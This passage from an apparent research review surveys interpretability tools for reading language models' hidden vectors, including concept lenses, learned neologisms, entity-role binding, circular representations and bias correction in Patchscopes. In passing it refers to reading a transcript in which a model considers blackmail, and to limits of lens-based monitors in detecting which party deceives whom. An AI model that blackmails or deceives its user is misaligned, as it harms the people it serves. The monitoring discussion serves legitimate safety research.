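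where μ<sub>w</sub> is the average for the word, μ is the average for all words, Σ records how the vectors vary and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The result is the direction that best separates passages leading up to this word from passages leading up to others. On the blackmail transcript, this lens produced the whole word "blackmail". It has some of the tuned lens's tendency to skip to the answer, though, and it can only find words that somebody put on the list.

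The Oracle Lens needs no list because it trains one model to propose phrases and another to turn phrases into vectors. Its phrases for an unremarkable word in an email sign-off in the blackmail transcript included "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him", which are much more informative than "black". But Gong and colleagues estimate that preparing the lens for one layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100, a high-end graphics processor.

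### Concept Lens

Gong and colleagues propose Concept Lens, a method that needs less computation. In their main example, Llama-3.1-8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model should first represent the concept of a black hole, which the prompt does not name. At layer 24, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth.

Concept Lens treats such tokens as possible beginnings of a phrase. It takes seeds from the lens's top 100 tokens and has the model, given the original prompt, complete each one into a concept of at most four tokens. This produces up to 25 candidate concepts per layer.

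The next step gives each candidate a vector. The model reads a fixed text that tells it to remember a concept, names the candidate C and continues with "The capital of France is Paris." Attention carries information about the candidate into this unrelated sentence. The researchers take the vectors there, subtract the average μ<sub>t</sub> for each position, and combine them with fixed weights α<sub>t</sub>:

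$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big)$$

Because the model reads the words in order, "black hole" and "hole black" can have different vectors. Finally, Concept Lens converts v<sub>C</sub> to the format of the layer under study and scores how closely its direction matches that of the original vector. It ranks the candidates alongside every token in the vocabulary, and a candidate's score does not depend on how likely the model was to propose it.

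To check the vectors, Gong and colleagues took 500 single-token words and forced the model to read each as two pieces, such as "air" and "port" for "airport". The vector derived from the pieces was closest to the correct word's lens direction in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% for the first piece alone or the average of both. Phrases that share a first token were harder, and the method correctly told the two apart in 26 of 37 pairs for Qwen3.6-27B and 25 for Llama-3.3-70B.

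The main test had 2,400 fill-in prompts, each requiring an unstated concept of two to four tokens. A prompt counted as a success if the concept ranked in the top ten at any layer in a wide middle range. Gong and colleagues ran all the prompts on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They tried the method with the Jacobian lens and with R-lens, a variant by Blank, Bhatia and Nanda that works better in early layers. They also gave the Template Lens a list of 38,400 concepts, three times the usual size.

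| Model | Concept Lens (Jacobian lens) | Concept Lens (R-lens) | Template Lens | Concept Lens (Jacobian lens), right phrase supplied | Template Lens, right phrase supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 61.9% | 19.9% | 91.9% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4% | 52.6% | 22.2% | 90.9% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5% | 55.7% | 21.0% | 98.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1% | 40.3% | 21.9% | 80.2% | 78.6% |
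| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5% | 61.8% | 23.5% | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| Average | 36.6% | 54.5% | 21.7% | 89.0% | 74.0% |

For the last two columns, the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates. Concept Lens then succeeded for 80.2 to 98.8% of prompts, so finding the candidates is a main bottleneck. Template Lens has the same problem, since its list contained only 25.7% of the concepts. An investigator can therefore test for a suspected phrase much more reliably than use the tool to find one.

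### How much of the ranking comes from the vector

The candidate search uses the prompt as well as the vector, so the model can solve the riddle again and propose "black hole". Without clues from the lens, the models' proposals included the right concept for 43.0 to 70.6% of prompts. Clues from R-lens raised this figure for four models but lowered it from 61.7% to 43.0% for Qwen3.6-27B. Finding the right phrase among the candidates is therefore weak evidence about the vector, and the rest of the evidence has to come from the scoring step.

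A ranking that did not use the vector did surprisingly well. Gong and colleagues ranked the candidate phrases by the probability the model assigned to them as text. When the right phrase was among the candidates proposed without a lens clue, this ranking put it in the top ten for 70.6 to 88.1% of prompts, compared with 85.1 to 98.3% for Concept Lens. The difference was less than four percentage points in three of the five models, even though Concept Lens could use its best layer.

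A better test keeps the candidates fixed and changes the vector. Each prompt has a partner that asks for the same property of a different concept. When the researchers scored a prompt's candidates against its partner's vector, success fell from 71.1% to 0.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 68.9% to 3.6% in Qwen3.6-27B, so the scores do depend on the vector. In another experiment, they removed the prompt's own concept from the model's vectors and added the partner's. The partner's answer entered the top ten and the original answer left it in 15.7% to 59.4% of trials, depending on the model and lens, compared with less than 2% when they used random directions.

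The headline rates also overstate how often a single reading succeeds, because Qwen3.6-27B could succeed at any of 52 layers. At layer 44 alone, the success rate was 1.1% with the Jacobian lens and 2.8% with R-lens. From the same vectors, the Oracle Lens's output mentioned the concept for 2.2% of prompts. Gong and colleagues note that this layer comes just before the range in which concepts become readable, so other layers would do better. Success also depends on how the prompt is worded. When they rewrote 1,518 of the prompts to end in a request for only the answer, Qwen3-14B's success rate with the Jacobian lens was between 0.3% and 4.2%, depending on the form of the prompt. The model may not have formed the concept at that point, and the benchmark has no independent record of whether it did.

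In one reading of an abstract concept, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two versions of a puzzle, one of which contradicted itself. Concept Lens ranked "contradiction between the statements" highly for the contradictory version and favoured "youngest person" for the consistent one. This is a single pair of prompts. Gong and colleagues classed 416 of the 2,400 benchmark prompts as abstract concepts, processes or properties but did not use the classes in their evaluation, so the results do not show whether these 416 were harder to read.

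### Concepts with no existing name

All these methods assume that the right phrase exists. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that machines and people divide up the world differently, so some machine concepts have no human word. Its examples come from board games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that surprised experts, and people still do not understand the general idea behind it. Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar, unnamed concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and successfully taught them to four grandmasters.

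Hewitt and colleagues concede that a longer description may be able to replace a missing word for any concept, but they argue that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. Without the word "house", for example, people would have to explain what a house is every time they mentioned a courthouse or a houseboat. If they are right, a reader that writes only a few sentences about each vector may not have room to describe a concept that has no name.

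A familiar word can also mislead. OpenAI found a single number inside a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new label, because it probably differs from human sentiment in ways that the old word hides. A tool that reads embeddings and labels it "sentiment" would be roughly right, but the label would give people no reason to look for the differences.

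### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested whether a model can define a word that it has learned only from examples. They added one token to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and kept all of the model's existing weights fixed. The only thing they trained was the new token's embedding e, the vector with which it enters the first layer:

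$$\min_{e}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,\,y^{+},\,y^{-})\big]$$

Here x is a question followed by "Give me a ~ answer", where the tilde stands for the new word. The answer y⁺ shows the intended concept, such as flattery, and y⁻ is the model's ordinary answer. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give y⁺ and less likely to give y⁻. Each word had 2,100 training examples, none of which described the concept.

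The researchers then asked Gemma what the word meant. This resembles self-interpretation, except that this vector comes from training, while an ordinary hidden vector comes from reading a text. The advantage is that the researchers know the correct description.

They check a definition with what they call plug-in evaluation. They put the definition in the prompt where the new word had been and measure whether the answers change in the same way. The score is the share of the gap that it closes between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples:

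$$\text{score} = \frac{x - \text{ordinary}}{\text{training examples} - \text{ordinary}}$$

Gemma gave "exact" as a synonym for the word that stood for short answers. Its ordinary answers averaged 787 words, and the short training examples averaged 90. Asking for an "exact" answer reduced the average to 537 words, which closes 36% of the gap between the two.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
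|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

Long descriptions did far better than single words, even though most of these concepts have ordinary names. Gemma rarely found those names. Its synonyms for the flattery word included "unrivaled" and "unique", and for the wrong-answer word it gave "small" and "tiny". The starting point of training may be part of the reason. The embeddings for flattery, refusals, wrong answers and "like" started as copies of the one for "single", and the synonyms for the "like" word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The short-answer word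 started from "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise" and "accurate". These synonyms seem to reflect the starting embedding more than what training changed.

### Definitions that work for the wrong reason

Hewitt and colleagues call odd synonyms that work on a model "machine-only synonyms". In an early experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for single-sentence answers. The researchers thought this was a failure until they tested it. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to one sentence. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, it cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the work, Hewitt adds that asking Gemma for a single sentence does not give the same terse tone, so "lack" may convey something that the obvious English phrase does not.

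But the reply that contained "lack" also included a confabulated claim that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". A description can contain both a useful word and an invented explanation, and only testing each claim can tell them apart.

A definition can pass the plug-in test without having the same meaning as the word, because the test measures only the quantity that the researchers chose. The long description for wrong answers scored 127%, more than the training examples themselves. It was an instruction to reply with a random word or a random string of characters, and to include misspellings. Following it makes answers wrong, but the training examples came from a request for factually wrong or flawed answers, which is a different idea.

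A larger model also helped write the long descriptions. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini-2.5-Flash condensed the answers into one instruction. Gemma's answers could display the behaviour as well as describe it. For the "like" word, Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini inferred the behaviour from how often Gemma used "like", not from any explanation. The resulting instruction asked for a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone" along with informal fillers. It closed only 32% of the gap, while the new word closed all of it, so the embedding held a usable concept that the description mostly failed to convey.

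The learned words were also less general than ordinary words. On average, five of them closed 101% of the gap in the sentence used for training, but 75% across a wider set of phrasings and 52% when a prompt combined two of the words. Training on ten different phrasings raised the average to 96% across the wider set and 76% for the combined prompts.

All seven concepts in the table are easy to state in English, which made the test possible but leaves open how well a model could define a concept that has no name. The researchers came closest to such a concept with a new word for answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer, which has a technical definition but no obvious everyday description. Gemma produced such answers 66.7% of the time when the prompt contained the new word, compared with 28.1% when it contained five examples instead. The researchers did not test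 whether Gemma could explain the word. Hewitt acknowledges that nobody has worked out when these self-descriptions succeed, and says they may be less likely to succeed for concepts that depend less on particular words.

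## Relations, roles and concepts that are not single directions

Even if every concept had a name, a list of names would not show how the concepts are related. A model planning to trick its user involves the same concepts as a user planning to trick the model, but the two cases call for very different responses from someone monitoring the model. Some concepts also have an order that separate names do not show, for example the days of the week. Both problems stem from a common assumption about how vectors represent concepts.

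### Concepts as directions

Most reading tools assume that each concept corresponds to a direction, and that a hidden vector is a weighted sum of the concepts active in it:

$$h = \sum_i a_i\, v_i$$

Here v<sub>i</sub> is the direction for concept i and a<sub>i</sub> is its strength, which is zero for nearly all concepts. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call this the linear representation hypothesis and split it into two claims, that every concept lies along a single line and that a vector is the sum of a few such concepts. Because the directions only have to be nearly at right angles to one another, a space with a few thousand dimensions can hold directions for far more than a few thousand concepts.

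The Jacobian lens has one direction per token. The *jacobian lens* page on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, uses the example of asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. For this question, the lens might list "spider", "legs" and "eight". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that such a list shows which concepts are present but not how they are bound together. A person can supply the connection here because it is common knowledge that spiders have eight legs. Common knowledge doesn't help with a fact that appears only in the text, such as which of two people lent the other a book.

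### Who lent the book

Suppose a model represents Alice as (1, 0) and Bob as (0, 1). If it simply adds these vectors, it gets (1, 1) whether Alice or Bob lent the book, so no method can recover the lender from this vector.

Suppose the model gives the lender a weight of 2 and the borrower a weight of 1. If Alice is the lender, the vector is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1). If Bob is the lender, it is (1, 2). The vector now represents the role, which a probe can decode by subtracting the second entry from the first. But a reader that only lists active concepts still outputs "Alice, Bob" both times. Ranking the names by strength would change the order, but a person would have to know that the stronger name means the lender and not, for instance, the person the text mentioned last.

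A more general scheme is the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) explains it in three steps. Each filler (here a person) and each role gets a vector of its own. Multiplying every entry of a filler's vector by every entry of its role's vector gives a matrix for the pair. Adding up the matrices then gives the whole structure:

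$$M = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

If the lender's role is (1, 0) and the borrower's is (0, 1), the two situations become

$$M_{\text{Alice lends}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{Bob lends}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows stand for Alice and Bob, and the columns for lender and borrower. Multiplying the matrix by the lender's vector gives the first column, which is Alice's vector in one case and Bob's in the other. Adding the two columns gives (1, 1) in both cases, and a list of concepts retains only this sum.

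The alternative would be a separate direction for each combination of name and role, such as "Alice as lender" or "Alice as borrower". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) argues that natural language would require far too many of these directions. With 10,000 names and 20 roles, there would be 200,000, whereas the tensor product can build every combination from only 10,020 vectors.

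### How models bind attributes to entities

Language models do keep track of who goes with what, or they could not answer simple questions about a text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts which state, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in that of Thailand. They found that a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model adds a kind of tag, which they call a binding ID vector, to both members of a pair. The vectors for entity e and attribute a in pair number k are

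$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The f terms encode the content, such as "Alice" or "France", and the b terms encode only the number of the pair. To answer a question about Alice, the model retrieves the attribute with the same pair number as hers.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags and used it to swap the tags on the two countries. The model's accuracy fell from at least 99% to 3% or less, because it now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the tags on the names as well brought accuracy back to at least 97%, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The tags also seem to depend little on the subject matter. In a version with three people, using tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 31% for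 random vectors.

Under this arrangement, someone who reads one vector at a time could describe each vector perfectly and still miss the relation between them. The vector at "France" may contain little more than "France" and "first pair", and the vector at "Alice" little more than "Alice" and "first pair". The match between the two "first pair" tags then represents the fact that Alice lives in France.

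Later studies found that models also bind in other ways. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used longer lists, and a short version shows how their test works. One text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In a second text Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the vector at the last position of the second text into the same position of the first and looked at the new answer:

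- "jam" means that the vector encoded a position, the second pair
- "ale" means that it encoded the name Ann, whose drink in the first text is ale
- "pie" means that it encoded a pointer to the answer itself.

The model used all three mechanisms. In lists of 20 groups, it relied mainly on position at the beginning and end, but position explained only about 20% of its behaviour in the middle, where it relied mainly on the other two. A combination of all three predicted the model's next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. So an accurate description of the vector at the last position might sometimes be "the second pair", which someone without the list could not interpret.

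Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, extended this to texts that give each person several attributes, such as "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm". In a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, the vectors at the place names formed a grid. One direction tracked the person's number and another the relation's number, both counted in the order the text introduced them. Shifting a vector one step along the relation direction lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the answer for the next relation. Large changes along random directions had little effect on accuracy. The two numbers are enough to retrieve "Perm", but they do not give the meaning of "resides in". That meaning may be elsewhere in the vector, or only in the vectors of the surrounding words.

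### Two people on one token

A single vector can also hold information about two characters at once. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, and trained probes on the vectors at the ends of sentences. The probes decoded the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait fairly well. The model used nearly unrelated directions for the two, so "the current character is brave" has a different direction from "the previous character was brave". Bogdan and Lindsey describe these directions as belonging to different slots.

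If a text says "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", a description of the vector at "cool" might mention tallness, and a person would naturally but mistakenly conclude that Bob is tall. Bogdan and Lindsey warn of the same mistake in automatic labelling of a model's internal features, which usually relies on the words immediately around where a feature is active.

The model used the two slots for different purposes. Changing the information about Alice on Bob's tokens affected its answer to "Who came after Alice?", and a related experiment made it report a conflict between neighbouring characters. But such changes had almost no effect on its answer to whether anyone in the list was tall, for which it relied on Alice's own tokens.

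This limit shows up in behaviour when a sentence puts two pairings on one word. After "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", many models could not reliably say what Bob prepares, and Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance. Most models were nearly perfect when each pairing had its own sentence. A model can reach 75% accuracy on the combined sentences by storing one pairing per word and guessing the other, so even that score would not show that it had stored both. The strongest models in the test, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, also handled the combined sentences, but how they do so is unknown. They may store both pairings in one vector or spread them over neighbouring tokens.

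### Whether the lens contains the roles

A list of concepts leaves out roles, but the part of the vector that the lens reads might still contain them, as with the weights in (2, 1). Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Bag of Concepts?* on Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models. They wrote families of sentences in which a person, such as a doctor, either treats someone or receives treatment. Within each family, they varied word order independently of role, so a probe could not identify the role just from who came first.

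The researchers then split each hidden vector into a sum of a few lens directions and a remainder. Linear probes recovered the role almost perfectly from the full vector but scored close to chance on the sum of lens directions. A random subspace with the same number of dimensions gave higher accuracy, so the small size of the lens part does not explain the low accuracy.

However, this test could only find a signal for roles that is the same for everyone, because the researchers always evaluated the probe on pairs of people that were not in its training data. It might miss a scheme like (2, 1), in which the role depends on the relative strength of two particular names. Learning to compare "doctor" with "nurse" does not help the probe compare two other names if those have their own directions.

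A second experiment pushed vectors along a separate direction for each person, which changed whom the model named as the one who acted in two of the three models. If these directions carried the binding, the effect should have depended on the person's actual role in the sentence, but this dependence was no greater than for control directions. Removing the ten most active lens directions specifically harmed answers about roles in only one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that the lens's directions can influence what a model says about roles without being what it uses to assign them. A monitor based on the lens could therefore show "model", "user" and "deceive" without showing who is deceiving whom, even though the full vector contains the answer.

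### Days on a circle

The first half of the linear representation hypothesis, that each concept lies along one line, also has exceptions. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. An idealised version, with Monday at angle zero, has these coordinates:

| Day | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
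|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

If we read only the first coordinate, we cannot tell Tuesday from Sunday or Thursday from Friday. A different single direction would make other days indistinguishable or put them in the wrong order, because no straight line can keep all seven days in sequence and also put Sunday next to Monday.

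Giving each day its own direction works better for identifying the day, since Tuesday's vector matches Tuesday's direction best. But Tuesday's vector also matches the directions for Monday and Wednesday with a strength of 0.62, so a list of active concepts might contain three days when the vector encodes only one.

The correct method is to read both coordinates together and convert them into an angle. Engels and colleagues trained a "circular probe" P to map the vector for day d to its point on the circle:

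$$P h \approx \big(\cos(2\pi d/7),\; \sin(2\pi d/7)\big)$$

They then tested whether models use the circle to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the vector's point on the circle to another day and replaced everything else in the vector with its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly, about what guessing would give. So finding a circle in a model's vectors doesn't prove that the model can calculate with it.

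Models may also calculate with something other than the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B computes the month six months after August. When the researchers copied part of the vector at layer 18 into an ordinary addition problem, the model output 14. It had apparently computed 6 + 8 and would have converted the result to February later. A faithful description of layer 18 would therefore include 14. If a description said "February" instead, the reader could have calculated that answer itself rather than found it in the vector.

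### Between Monday and Tuesday

If the days of the week lie on a circle, the points between two days might represent times such as Monday night. Engels and colleagues saw signs of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly closer to Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but give good reasons to doubt that the points between days have such meanings. Clock times moved a day's vector by at most 6.3°, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts, whereas neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart.

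In a steering experiment with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day's vector halfway to the next day's changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle shifted it by one to two hours. The model therefore encodes the time of day almost entirely outside the circle.

Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps on the circle either. For "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vectors mostly stayed near the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even. A method that used only the angle would identify a day but miss the uncertainty. Steering around the circle in an early layer also changed the model's output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model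 has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. A point halfway between two of them may have no meaning. However, weekdays are discrete, so the result may not apply to concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

### Character counts on a curve

Numbers can lie on more complicated curves. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, which ran up to 150 in their data. A linear probe predicted this count with an R² of 0.985, which would mean a typical error of about five characters if the counts were spread evenly.

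A single direction can give roughly the right count even when the model doesn't store the count along a straight line. In this model, the average vectors for the 150 counts formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that one dimension would not be enough, partly because it limits resolution. Fitting 150 distinguishable points on a line requires either very long vectors or very small gaps, while a curve that bends through several dimensions can keep the points apart using vectors of similar length.

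The second is that the model has to compare the count with the width of the line. Attention compares two vectors by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the results, so in one dimension it multiplies two numbers. A count of 45 in a 50-character line gives 2,250, and a count of 30 in a 100-character line gives 3,000. The second line is far from full but has the higher score, so the model can't use a threshold on the score to decide when to break the line. If the counts and widths lie on a curve, the model can rotate one set of vectors so that the match is strongest when the count is slightly below the width. The researchers found attention heads that do this.

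Breaking the vector into separate features only partly reveals the character count. Ten features covered the range of counts, including one for about 35 to 55 characters and another for about 45 to 65. A list of features would show both ranges, but the count depends on their relative strengths. A better method would be to project the vector into the six-dimensional subspace and find the nearest point on the curve. Replacing only the part of the vector in this subspace changed where the model broke the line.

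### What a written description could add

Free-text readers can avoid these limits in principle. A sentence has a subject and an object, so it can express who lent the book. The reader is also a full neural network, whose layers can compare tags or calculate an angle. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that written descriptions can express relationships that the lens cannot.

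There is little evidence so far that readers reliably describe relations, roles or concepts that are not single directions. The TextWorld test of SelfIE, in which the reader had to match an object such as a door with its state, was a simple case of binding, but it did not test whether a reader can distinguish a lender from a borrower. The experiments on weekdays and character counts used probes and interventions, which show that the embeddings contain the information but not that a reader would describe it. A suitable test for roles would compare descriptions of near-identical sentences in which two people trade places.

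A reader that receives only one vector will probably have difficulty with binding tags, because it has no second tag to compare with the first. More specialised tools can make this comparison. Dai and colleagues report that Feng and others followed up the work on tags with "propositional probes", which extract explicit logical statements from a model's vectors. A reader that is a copy of the target model may also have trouble with the slot for the previous character, since the model made so little use of it when answering direct questions. Training might overcome this, but Bogdan and Lindsey did not test it.

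Writing in full sentences can also force a reader to specify roles that the vector doesn't encode. If a vector contains only the plain sum (1, 1), the list "Alice, Bob" is incomplete but correct. To write "Alice lent Bob a book", the reader has to choose a lender, and if it is guessing, it will be wrong about half the time.

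## Meanings that depend on the context

A word's hidden vector depends on the text before it. A text can give a familiar word a new property or even a new meaning, and the vector may then encode something it would not encode elsewhere. A probe or lens fitted on other texts can misread such a vector. A reader receives the vector but not the text, so it may describe what is usually true of the word instead of what is true of it in this text.

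### A purple broccoli

In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Concept Lens, measured how often readers make this mistake. In their main example, the source text is "Here is a purple broccoli". Because "purple" comes first, attention can carry it to the position of "broccoli". The researchers copy the vector from that position into the prompt "The color of x is green or purple?", in place of x. The reader answers "green", the colour of broccoli in most texts.

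Their dataset has 1,146 objects. For each one, they found the two colour words that occurred with it most often in part of RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's Llama models. The source text always gave the object the less common of the two colours. The researchers also asked each model, with no inserted vector, which of the two colours the object has, then again with the options swapped. If the model chose the more common colour both times, they counted the object as biased for that model. This gave 166 biased objects for Llama-2-7B, 344 for Llama-3.2-1B, 483 for Llama-3-8B and 516 for Qwen3-4B. Smaller sets of questions covered gender, culture (a person's birthplace or religion) and age.

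The measure of faithfulness is the show rate, the share of answers that name the property given in the source text:

$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer}_i = a_{i,\text{text}}\big]$$

Here D is the set of test items, and the bracket equals 1 if the answer is the text's property and 0 otherwise. The researchers averaged the rate over both orders of the options. For colours, the rate was on average 18.84% lower for biased objects than for the others, and the difference ranged from 11.84% to 28.47% across the four models.

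This is reasonable evidence that usual associations distort the answers, but the way the researchers chose the biased objects makes the size of the drop hard to interpret. If a reader extracts from the vector only that the object is broccoli, it will answer "green" in both orders of the options, because broccoli was classed as biased for producing that result. The show rate will then be zero. For an object without a strong association, models tend to pick whichever option comes first, which gives a show rate of 50%. The two groups would therefore differ even if the reader received no information about the text's colour.

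For the same reason, a show rate of 50% may mean that the reader ignored the vector. Two of the four models scored exactly 50% on the age questions, which is the score they would get by always choosing the same position.

It is also uncertain how often the vector encoded the property at all. The researchers used the logit lens to check whether a layer favoured the text's property over the usual one, but they averaged the results over the whole dataset. In one part of the gender set, the word "man" or "woman" comes after the occupation in the source sentence. Attention doesn't extend to later words, so the vector at that mention of the occupation cannot contain the gender.

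Gong, Yang and colleagues trace the bias to word frequencies. For each one-standard-deviation increase in the difference between how often an object occurs with each colour, the odds that a model was biased rose by a factor of 5.7 to 9.3. However, frequency poorly predicted which individual objects would show the bias. A biased object received a higher predicted risk than an unbiased one only 58 to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

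### Subtracting the usual answer

The proposed correction, BALOR (Bias Alignment through Logit Recalibration), runs the reader on two prompts. One prompt, T, contains the inserted vector. The other, T\*, contains the ordinary word "broccoli" and no inserted vector, so its answer reflects only what the model already associates with the word. BALOR combines the scores that the two runs give to each possible next token y, before the model turns them into probabilities:

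$$s(y) = (1+\alpha)\,l(y \mid T) \;-\; \alpha\,l(y \mid T^*)$$

The number α sets the strength of the correction. The following scores are invented to show how it works with α = 1:

| | "green" | "purple" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word, T\* | 5 | 1 |
| Inserted vector, T | 4 | 3 |
| BALOR | 2 × 4 − 5 = 3 | 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 |

With the vector alone, "green" still wins, and "purple" has a probability of 27% if these are the only two candidates. After the correction, this rises to 88%. What matters is how far the vector moved the scores. If d is the score of "purple" minus the score of "green", the formula becomes

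$$d_{\text{BALOR}} = d_T + \alpha\,(d_T - d_{T^*})$$

In the example, d is −4 for the ordinary word and −1 for the vector, so the vector moved d by 3 towards purple. The corrected difference is −1 + 3α, and any α above 1/3 changes the answer to purple.

When an answer has several tokens, BALOR repeats the calculation for each one. The more stable version adds each chosen token to both prompts, so the two runs still differ only in whether they contain the vector or the word. The table gives its show rates on the biased items, with the rate for ordinary Patchscopes first.

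| Model | Colour | Gender | Culture | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 37% → 49% | 24% → 46% | 37% → 54% | 50% → 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39% → 72% | 3% → 60% | 36% → 58% | 50% → 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23% → 56% | 0% → 54% | 10% → 40% | 67% → 71% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48% → 73% | 35% → 76% | 46% → 74% | 57% → 78% |

The average of these 16 results rises from 35% to 61%. The researchers claim a relative improvement of up to 33%, but this figure matches the largest percentage-point gain for colours.

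The reader did much worse when the prompt did not name the options. In this version, the prompt contained a few completed examples about other objects, and the reader had to continue "the color of x is". This is closer to how people would use a reader, since an investigator often does not know which options to offer. Ordinary Patchscopes named the text's colour for only 5 to 18% of biased objects, and BALOR raised this to between 48 and 70%. But the examples all gave their objects the less common colour, which may itself have led the reader to give unusual answers.

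Simpler remedies were unreliable. Telling Llama-2-7B to use only internal evidence raised its show rate on the gender questions from 35% to 82% in this version, above BALOR's 38%, but lowered it on colours from 5% to 3%.

BALOR can only amplify a difference that the vector already makes. If the vector does not encode purple, or the reader cannot extract it, d is −4 in both runs and stays at −4 for every α. The method also requires someone to know which word the vector came from and which property to ask about, so it is of little use for finding a concept nobody anticipated.

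It may also report unusual properties that are not in the source text. Suppose the text mentions ordinary broccoli, and the reader recognises the vegetable a little less clearly from its vector than from its name. The difference might be −3 with the vector and −4 with the word. For α = 1, the corrected difference is −2, and the reader still answers "green". For α = 4, the highest value tested, it is +1, and the reader answers "purple". The test could not reveal such errors because every source text gave the object the less common property, so a reader that always named that property would have had a perfect show rate. To measure faithfulness in both directions, the dataset would also need texts in which objects have their usual properties, such as green broccoli.

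### What averaging does to a lens

The Jacobian lens also measures a vector's usual effect, by averaging over 1,000 prompts. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, this averaging keeps the model's general tendency to say a word and drops how the concept is used in a particular prompt.

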